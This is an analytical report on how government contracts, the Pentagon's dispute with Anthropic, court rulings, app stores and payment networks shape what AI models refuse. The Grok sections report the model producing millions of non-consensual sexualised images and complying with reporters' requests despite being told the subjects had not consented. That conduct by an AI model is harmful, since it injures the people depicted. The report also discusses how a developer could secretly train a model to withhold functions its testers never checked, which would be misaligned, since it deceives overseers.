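GSA released the final text of the clause in a memo that it updated on 28 September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the agency adopted the clause as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its published purchasing regulation before formally changing it. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts.

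On 27 November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) described the clause as a deviation with formal rulemaking still to follow. At the start of December 2026, vendors that sell AI to the government through GSA were therefore bound by the clause, but there was no permanent regulation. GSA had also scheduled the clause for a November update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of long-term contracts for commercial products and services.

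Will lists many changes between the June and final versions and doesn't mention the ban on refusals coming back. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared. So has the rule against embedding partisan judgements. Instead, contractors must make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model:

- "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis"
- to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity

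The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

An agency could read the duty to "respond" as a weaker form of the old ban on refusals. The FDA scientist's question about milk is a request for analysis, so the agency might argue that the vendor must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer it. This reading would also cover training, which the March draft exempted. The vendor could reply that the sentence concerns the quality of answers, and that reasonable efforts leave room for a filter against poisoning. The vendor's reading seems more natural because GSA had already removed the explicit ban, but the wording doesn't rule out the agency's reading.

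The clause also takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But a usage policy that forbids the FDA's question about milk conflicts with the clause only if the clause gives the FDA a right to an answer.

Contractors still have to report weaker guardrails within seven days. The government may suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. GSA capped decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, so a contractor that lost a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000.

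Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about political pressure. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, as saying the changes reflected how "unworkable" the neutrality requirement was. The government still reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought an official could still use the wording on accuracy and objectivity to "force the hand of a vendor".

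GSA's softer wording doesn't replace the Energy Department's clause. A vendor could therefore owe GSA reasonable efforts towards objectivity and owe the Energy Department a model that is neutral by default.

### Effects on the models

These rules have had a documented effect on contracts, but any effect on the models is harder to establish. The ban on refusals never took effect, though a vendor could have loosened a filter in the spring of 2026 in anticipation of it. Palantir and Nvidia responded to the June draft by asking GSA to change its terms, which doesn't show whether anyone changed a model.

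If a vendor changed a model, system prompt or published bias test and gave the rules as its reason, that would be good evidence that the rules had an effect. The timing of a change is not enough to show this, because vendors had other reasons to work on political bias. OpenAI had promised users freedom from arbitrary restrictions five months before the executive order, and Meta settled with Robby Starbuck about two weeks after the order.

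A vendor might also change only the version the government uses. Under the March draft, GSA would have tested each system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a vendor could have passed with a special system prompt and left its public chatbot unchanged. If a vendor retrained its main model instead, answers would change for everyone. The public would have trouble learning why, because the Energy Department can ask for a summary of a contractor's bias tests, but its clause doesn't require anyone to publish that summary.

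## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand

GSA's clause covers civilian purchases. The Pentagon made its own demand about what the military may do with AI companies' models. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), issued an AI strategy for the department. In a subsection titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract to buy AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

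A vendor that accepts this provision lets the government use its model for any lawful purpose, even one the vendor's usage policy prohibits, but doesn't promise that the model will answer. Two months later, GSA released a draft ban on discretionary refusals that would have required something close to that promise from vendors serving civilian agencies.

### From a contract to a blacklist

Anthropic was already a Pentagon supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

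Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. By January 2026, for example, they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic had always prohibited use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which could kill without a person deciding to fire.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all of its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic didn't think Claude was reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and it believed that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. Amodei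 repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a security risk and essential to the government.

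Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

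Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the July agreement. Most of that loss would have come from customers other than the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the dispute, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work for the FDA.

### Contract terms, vendor controls and trained refusals

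Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A contract term, a remote switch and a trained refusal could each work as a veto, but the public argument often treated them as the same thing. The California court's findings separate them:

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov, the version for national security users |
|---|---|---|
| What the contract prohibits | Everything in Anthropic's usual usage policy | Fewer uses, but always mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
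| What Anthropic can monitor | Safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time | Software records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts |
| What Anthropic can block or switch off | Safeguards can sometimes intervene | Nothing after delivery |
| What the model refuses | Some requests from a public health agency in 2025 | Depends on how Anthropic trained it before delivery |

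The department has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic delivers the model to the department or to a main contractor, and then can't open, alter or shut down the copy. To change how Claude Gov behaves, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department would test before anyone could use it. This account comes from Anthropic's sworn evidence, which the government didn't rebut. By August the government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to delivered models.

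The two restrictions were therefore only promises. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search millions of Americans' messages, the government would have broken its agreement, but Anthropic couldn't have stopped the search and probably wouldn't have known about it.

The clearest example of a refusal in the case came in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Government lawyers cited the episode repeatedly, but the judge, Rita Lin, found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. She attributed the refusals to the agency's use of a commercial model instead of Claude Gov, which implies that the government version would have refused less.

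*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models to meet the Pentagon's demand. The later court findings make that doubtful. Anthropic could have deleted both restrictions from the contract without changing the model's weights. It would have needed a new model only if training had made Claude Gov decline the restricted work, or if the Pentagon had wanted a guarantee that the model would do it. Amodei's emails were mainly about whether Claude could do the work safely.

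The government's remaining technical worry, which it raised in court, was that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery to match the company's moral views. Anthropic could do this in principle, because a model might pass every test and still decline a request that the testers hadn't thought to try.

But Lin noted that signing the Pentagon's contract wouldn't have removed that risk, because a company can secretly train a model regardless of what it has signed. Any other developer could do the same. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company.

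### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model with no restrictions.

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within about a day of Hegseth's post. It claimed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording that OpenAI published is much weaker than these red lines, which look at least as strict as Anthropic's. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The surveillance term prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, which, as Lawfare points out, could allow monitoring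 with slight constraints.

If the department's policy required an officer to approve every drone strike, OpenAI's contract would prohibit using its model to strike without that approval. But if Hegseth rewrote the policy, the prohibition could disappear without OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed until Anthropic agreed to remove it. OpenAI's terms are therefore close to "any lawful use" with some of the existing rules written out.

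OpenAI also claimed that it would keep control of its safety systems. If so, it can use its own filter to block requests that the contract permits, a power Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff, though his company had just lost the Pentagon's business and OpenAI was gaining it.

OpenAI may also be reluctant to use such a power. Sam Altman told employees that they might think a particular military strike was bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. He was talking about military decisions, not filters, but a company that takes this view would have trouble justifying a filter that stopped a lawful operation.

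Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when the platform launched in December 2025. The department wanted Anthropic to accept all lawful uses as a condition of joining the platform, so Google may have accepted a similar term, but its presence there doesn't prove that it did. Google also had a financial interest in the dispute because it owned at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Some Google and OpenAI employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

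More is publicly known about some of these terms than others. Hegseth's strategy is public, and the lawsuits revealed Anthropic's restrictions and some of its emails with the department. OpenAI quoted only selected terms from its contract, and a definition or exception elsewhere in the contract could change what they mean. xAI reportedly accepted "no restrictions," but the report does not quote its terms.

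### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws require challenges to be filed in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims against Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older law.

Lin found, drawing much of her evidence from officials' own words, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had imposed the same two restrictions for two years, and in that time the government had praised Claude and raised no security concerns about the restrictions.

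The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused the terms without saying so publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because the private negotiations had stayed polite and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the disagreement became public. She also pointed out that agencies had continued to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which would be odd if they suspected the company of sabotage.

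The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a national security system, and Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit this description. She found that Hegseth had skipped required steps and denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law also didn't authorize him to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Lin accepted that the department can choose whichever AI vendor it likes, so her ruling doesn't give Anthropic a right to keep its restrictions in a government contract. But in her view, the department couldn't punish the company for defending those restrictions in public.

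### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had made the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it. On 25 September, the court upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The judges disagreed about the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which defines a supply chain risk to include the risk that someone will sabotage a product's design or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies bad intent, like the words around it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains how the majority rejected this. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny"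 as "to decline to grant or allow". They considered what Anthropic did and treated its reasons as irrelevant.

These definitions come close to describing how a developer makes a model refuse. A company that trains a model to decline requests to select targets is designing it to withhold a function. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably call this a supply chain risk even if the company had announced the refusal in advance and had good safety reasons for it. OpenAI's claimed control over its safety systems might meet the definitions more easily than Anthropic's contract terms did, because OpenAI could actually block some uses.

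Katsas was also concerned about how models behave, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, he had called the model unpredictable and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's inability to switch off Claude Gov doesn't fully answer this concern, because a model can stop mid-task without Anthropic's intervention. Models from vendors that accept every lawful use can also stop this way.

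The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, attributing the designation to Anthropic's refusal to agree to contract terms and not to its speech, as the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) puts it. The two courts drew opposite conclusions about this from the same events. Their disagreement about what counts as a risk is easier to explain, because the older law refers to an adversary who might "subvert" a system, and "subvert" is harder to read as neutral than "manipulate".

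Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested a narrower purpose.

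On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal in the California case.

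### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that elected officials should set the limits on the military. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or a surveillance programme, but neither can vote on Anthropic's usage policy, so the public can't easily reverse a private company's decision to restrict lawful operations.

Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. The practical objection is that a ship's crew couldn't wait for an executive to answer the phone while a swarm of drones approached. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* about the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

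Anthropic's best argument is that it offered to leave. The department had other vendors and could have ended the contract. A supplier may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and a model's developer usually knows more than the buyer about how the model fails. A lawful strike can still kill the wrong people if Claude misidentifies the target. In its brief, Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, but objected to using a law against sabotage to punish a company for its negotiating position.

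Other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, which gave the department one good reason to do more than cancel its own contract. The government's concern about reliability is a reason to exclude Claude from those products, whether or not the 2018 law allows it. But banning the same contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, such as drafting advertisements, does not make military systems more reliable. The government's case for replacing Claude is therefore much stronger than its case for Hegseth's wider order, which Lin blocked.

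### Whether any model's refusals changed

The dispute had large documented effects on contracts and access. Within days of Trump's order, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the health department started cutting off Claude. Their employees could no longer get answers from it because they had lost access, not because Claude had become more cautious.

Changes to contracts don't prove that refusals changed either. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the department during the talks, but Claude Gov's monitoring software couldn't block requests, so the model may have answered as before. OpenAI's and xAI's models may also have answered as before.

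The CDC episode is better evidence that a government customer can get a model to refuse less. The agency ran into refusals, and Anthropic worked to fix them. But this happened in 2025, before Hegseth issued his strategy, and the CDC had an ordinary customer problem, much like the biologists and security firms that now apply for less restricted versions of Claude.

Outsiders can't run a before-and-after test on a classified network. The department is better placed to run one because it already tests each new Claude model against earlier baselines before approving it. It could compare refusals by OpenAI, xAI and Google models in the same way, though a new version may also refuse less because its developer improved the training for every customer.

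Developers now have a reason to loosen their government models even if nobody asks them to. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company could lose far more than one contract if its model surprises a commander by refusing. But the government has also pushed developers to tighten their models, as it did with its June order over Fable 5's safeguards. A developer can satisfy both demands by selling the military a model that refuses little and giving the public one that refuses more.

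## App stores and payment networks

A developer usually needs other companies' help to sell a chatbot to the public. Apple and Google run the stores where most people get phone apps, and card networks such as Visa and Mastercard carry the payments. Each can tell an AI company to block some kinds of content or lose customers. In January 2026 Apple threatened to remove Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make millions of sexualised images.

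### How app review works

Developers submit every iPhone app and update to Apple, which checks it against written guidelines. Apple's *App Review* puts the wait at less than 24 hours for 90% of submissions. If an app fails, Apple tells the developer which guideline it broke. The developer can then fix and resubmit the app or appeal to the App Review Board.

When Apple rejects an update, the previous version normally stays in the store, so people can still download the app but the developer can't release new features. Removal is worse for the developer, because new customers can no longer get the app. Apple can also expel a developer from its programme.

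This review process works better for software that behaves the same way after approval than for a chatbot. Grok's answers come from xAI's servers, so xAI can change what Grok refuses without submitting anything for review, and a reviewer who tests it may get different answers a few days later. Apple bans hidden features and requires developers to describe new ones, but it also depends on outsiders to report problems. It contacted xAI about Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage.

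In June 2026 Apple spelled out a procedure for apps with user-generated content. Apple asks the developer to remove any offending content and provide "a plan to improve your compliance", according to the guidelines quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Depending on the response, Apple may remove the app until it improves. Apple had already treated xAI similarly in January.

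### What the stores prohibit

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* make developers responsible for everything in their apps, including chatbots. Google Play has a separate policy for AI, *AI-Generated Content*, and sets out its rules on sexual material in *Inappropriate Content*.

| Subject | Apple | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | No "overtly sexual or pornographic material" | No pornography or content meant to be sexually gratifying, with exceptions for education and art |
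| Images of real people | A ban on apps that make intimate images without consent, reported in October 2026 | No apps that claim to undress people, and no non-consensual sexual deepfakes |
| AI output | Chatbots offered inside an app must follow all the guidelines | Developers must prevent their AI from generating restricted content |
| Reporting | A filter, a way to report content, timely responses and a way to block abusive users | A way to report offensive content without leaving the app |
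| Age | Developers must answer the rating questions honestly and restrict minors' access to chatbots that exceed the app's rating | An outside rating system, the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), assigns ratings |

CaraComp's *Deepfake Protection* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face recognition software, reports the October ban. It also says that a new guideline, 2.5.19, forbids developers from hiding harmful features during review.

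Google's AI policy calls for refusals more directly than Apple's, because it requires developers to stop the model from generating prohibited content. Google (2024) warned in June that it may reject or remove AI apps that don't comply. Apple jokes about its own vagueness by borrowing a Supreme Court justice's line, "I'll know it when I see it", and neither company says how often a model must refuse for an app to pass review.

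A developer risks removal if its app shows content the stores prohibit, but refusing too much carries no such risk because neither store requires an app to answer lawful requests. A chatbot that writes explicit fiction for adults may be legal and still break both stores' rules. Its developer could offer the fiction on a website and have the phone app refuse to write it.

App stores can use age ratings as a milder alternative to removing an app. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023) reported that in early 2023 Apple gave its 17+ rating to some chatbot apps, including Microsoft's Bing, which had no such rating on Google Play. Apple has since replaced 17+ with 16+ and 18+. A rating can keep teenagers away from a chatbot without changing what it tells adults, but only if the rating is accurate. In a July 2026 letter to Google, Senator Ossoff's office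 (2026) cited research finding that 90% of apps on Google Play have the lowest rating, 3+, and that none has an adults-only rating.

### The images Grok made

xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok in August 2025. Grok also has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns, where anyone could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had made 311,762 images in the nine days leading up to his posts, and it made over 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

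The New York Times had AI models sort 525,000 of the images Grok posted on X and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images from that period would have been sexualised.

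CCDH's estimate is higher partly because it included men and children, and anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither group could tell from a picture whether the person shown had agreed to it, so CCDH's 3 million may include images made with consent. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. Even if CCDH classified every image correctly, a sample count that small means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

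### Apple's letter and xAI's limits

On 9 January three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. They argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that app stores are safer than downloading apps directly (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google*). Apple relies partly on that claim to defend its control of iPhone apps, so losing it would hurt Apple far more than losing its income from Grok.

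Apple replied privately on 30 January, and NBC News obtained the letter and reported on it in April. Apple told the senators that it had found that both apps violated its guidelines and had demanded a plan for better moderation. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough". In the next round, Apple accepted X but rejected Grok again and warned that "the app could be removed from the App Store", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. After more changes, Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

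The published extracts don't date either rejection. They show only that Apple had approved Grok by 30 January. xAI's public announcements and the pressure from others are easier to date:

| Date in January 2026 | Limits that xAI or X introduced | Pressure from others |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | None | France opens an investigation, and the non-profit AI Forensics publishes an analysis of 20,000 images |
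| 8–9 | Only paying subscribers can make images through Grok's X account | Senators write to Apple and Google |
| 10–12 | None | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 | Grok's X account stops editing real people into revealing clothing. Grok on X also stops generating such images of real people wherever they are illegal | California opens an investigation, and 28 campaign groups ask Google to remove both apps |
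| 16 | None | California orders X and xAI to stop |
| 26 | None | The European Commission announces an investigation |

MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls Apple "the instigator of the changes", which goes further than the evidence supports. Apple may have contacted xAI before 9 January, but French investigators had also contacted the company by then, and reporters around the world were asking about the images.

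X's regional block looks more like a response to governments than to Apple. Apple's guidelines don't depend on whether an image is illegal where the user lives, so blocking images only in certain countries would have been an odd way to satisfy them. X said it applied the block in the UK to comply with a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes, according to TechSpot.

Apple's role is clearer in the changes to the Grok app. The limits of 9 and 14 January applied to X, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that people could still make pictures in the separate Grok app without paying. That fits Apple's account that X met the guidelines before Grok did. Apple then got xAI to change the Grok app again before approving it, which is good evidence that Apple had an effect. But no public announcement matches that last change.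 heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* reports only that xAI promised Apple restrictions on image editing and stronger access controls. After NBC's report, X listed safeguards such as prompt filters and frequent model updates, but did not say which ones Apple had required.

### What Grok did after the limits

AI Forensics sampled images from Grok's X account before and after the first limits (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). From 25 December to 1 January, 53% of the sampled images showed people in minimal attire, but by 13–14 January fewer than 10% did. Most of the fall therefore came before X announced its ban on editing real people into revealing clothes. The subscription rule may have driven away the users who made such requests, or xAI may have added safeguards before announcing them.

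Grok remained much more permissive outside X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from Grok's own service in January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Researchers and reporters easily got similar results. WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* reports that testers using free accounts on Grok's website in the UK and the US were able to remove clothing from pictures of two men.

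The most careful test of refusals came from Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters uploaded photos of themselves and each other, all clothed, and asked Grok to put the people in sexual or humiliating poses. They often told Grok that the person hadn't agreed to this. In one request, a reporter said a colleague was shy and had been abused as a child, and asked for an outrageous pose to embarrass him. Grok produced two pictures of him in a bikini.

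| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Reuters couldn't tell whether the second rate was lower because of a change in the model or policy, or because of randomness. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that Grok had improved, and the reporters had no results from before 14 January for comparison. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok called only seven of the 24 failed requests inappropriate. For the others, it sometimes returned nothing, a generic error or a picture of somebody else, so a user couldn't have told some of those refusals from a fault.

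Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, so refusing these requests was technically possible in January 2026. If Apple had required Grok to match its rivals, Apple could hardly have approved a version that behaved as Grok did on 27 January. However, Apple may have approved the final version after that date.

Later checks found less abuse, but it continued. In April NBC News documented dozens of sexualised images that Grok had made in the previous month without the subjects' consent. Some users had switched from putting people in bikinis to putting them in towels, sports bras and skintight superhero costumes. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website in June and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos. The links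 were undated, so some of this material may have been old.

### Google's silence and uneven enforcement

Google had at least as much reason as Apple to act. It has banned apps that claim to undress people since a wave of them appeared in 2020 and 2021, and it added non-consensual sexual deepfakes to the list in 2023, according to *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google's rules*. The same article reports that Google Play rated Grok suitable for teenagers and that Google had done nothing about the images when the article was written. Google didn't respond to The Record for its article *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X*, and its parent company, Alphabet, didn't respond to Reuters. Apple was also silent in public, and its actions are known only because its letter leaked. Google may also have pressed xAI in private, but no similar letter has become public.

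Apple gave xAI several chances to fix Grok while the app stayed in the store. Smaller developers describe Apple as less patient. In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a post on Apple's developer forum, one developer faced expulsion for allegedly trying to evade review. It had audited its app and concluded that the risky content included user-uploaded templates for pictures of people kissing or hugging. The post gives only the developer's side, and Apple may have had better reasons than those it describes. Still, a small company that depends on the App Store has good reason to block even pictures of people hugging.

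The senators drew a different comparison, with apps for reporting immigration enforcement. They considered these apps lawful and complained that Apple and Google had quickly removed them after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. A store's decision may therefore depend on who complains as well as on what the app does.

Apple and Google also miss many small apps. In 2024 Apple removed three apps that advertised non-consensual nude images, but only after 404 Media sent it links to them. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then removed several. In November Apple removed 19 more that hid deepfake tools behind ordinary features (AppleInsider, 2026, *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers*).

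Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) tested the app stores' age limits in October. The watchdog group set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. The accounts had access to 135 apps that could undress people in photos or put them into explicit videos. The group could download dozens of these apps even with parental controls on, and apps that the stores later removed still worked on the test phones.

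The group puts the apps' total revenue at $3.9 billion. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) describes this as money made by Apple and Google, but the group attributes it to the apps, and a store keeps only a commission. The apps average about 40 million downloads each, so the list probably includes popular general-purpose tools that earned most of their money from other features. Sherman wrote in December that both stores still carried Grok.

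### The website and the weights

Apple can't review websites, and in its guidelines it refers developers who don't like its rules to the web: "For everything else there is always the open Internet." Someone who gets a refusal in the Grok app can open Grok's website on the same iPhone and try again. If Apple had removed the app, xAI would have lost customers and Grok would have been less convenient to use, but the removal wouldn't have stopped anyone with a browser from making the images.

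An app store also doesn't need a developer to retrain its model. Apple can judge only what the app does, so a filter that blocks the word "bikini" may satisfy a reviewer as well as a model trained not to undress people. xAI hasn't explained how it built each limit, but the regional block can't have come from the weights alone, because the same weights can serve users in London and Los Angeles. Some later workarounds also suggest narrow rules. Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

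If xAI relied on filters, it could apply them only to the phone apps, which would be the obvious choice for a developer that wants to keep its app in the store at the lowest cost.

### How payment rules reach AI websites

Card networks can put pressure on websites that app stores can't reach. Visa and Mastercard usually do this indirectly. They set rules for banks, the banks pass them to payment processors, and the processors write them into contracts with websites. A network can fine a bank whose customers break the rules, so the bank and the processor both have a reason to drop a risky website even if its content is legal.

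Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks to make sure that adult websites check the age and identity of everyone shown, review material before publishing it and resolve complaints within seven business days. These rules suit filmed pornography better than AI images, which may show an invented person with no identity to check or, in a deepfake, a real person who probably never agreed to it. A processor can avoid both problems by refusing to serve websites that generate explicit images.

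Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and generate pictures with them. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm, and told users that payment companies were behind the change. In May it announced that its card processor was still withdrawing over AI-generated adult content and that card payments would stop on 23 May.

That same month Civitai banned models and images that depict real people, including harmless ones. It told users that it had to do this to continue talks with other payment companies. Companies rarely attribute a specific content rule to a specific commercial demand in public. The demand stayed private, so outsiders can't tell whether Civitai went further than the payment companies asked.

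The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May, may also have prompted the new rule. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. That could explain a ban on sexual images of real people, but it doesn't easily explain a ban on a model that draws a famous actor fully clothed, so the payment companies probably account for much of the rule's breadth.

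The threat of losing card payments works because that loss would cost a website more than banning some content. Suppose a website earns $100,000 a month, with $90,000 paid by card and half the total dependent on adult images. In this invented example, banning the images would leave it with $50,000, while losing card payments would leave it with $10,000 if nobody switched to another payment method. It would therefore earn more by banning the images, even if they are lawful. Keeping them could earn more if enough customers paid in cryptocurrency, which Civitai continued to accept.

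Civitai also can't enforce its rules on models that people have already downloaded. It can delete its copy of a model that imitates an actor, but a user who saved the weights can still run them at home, where no payment processor is involved.

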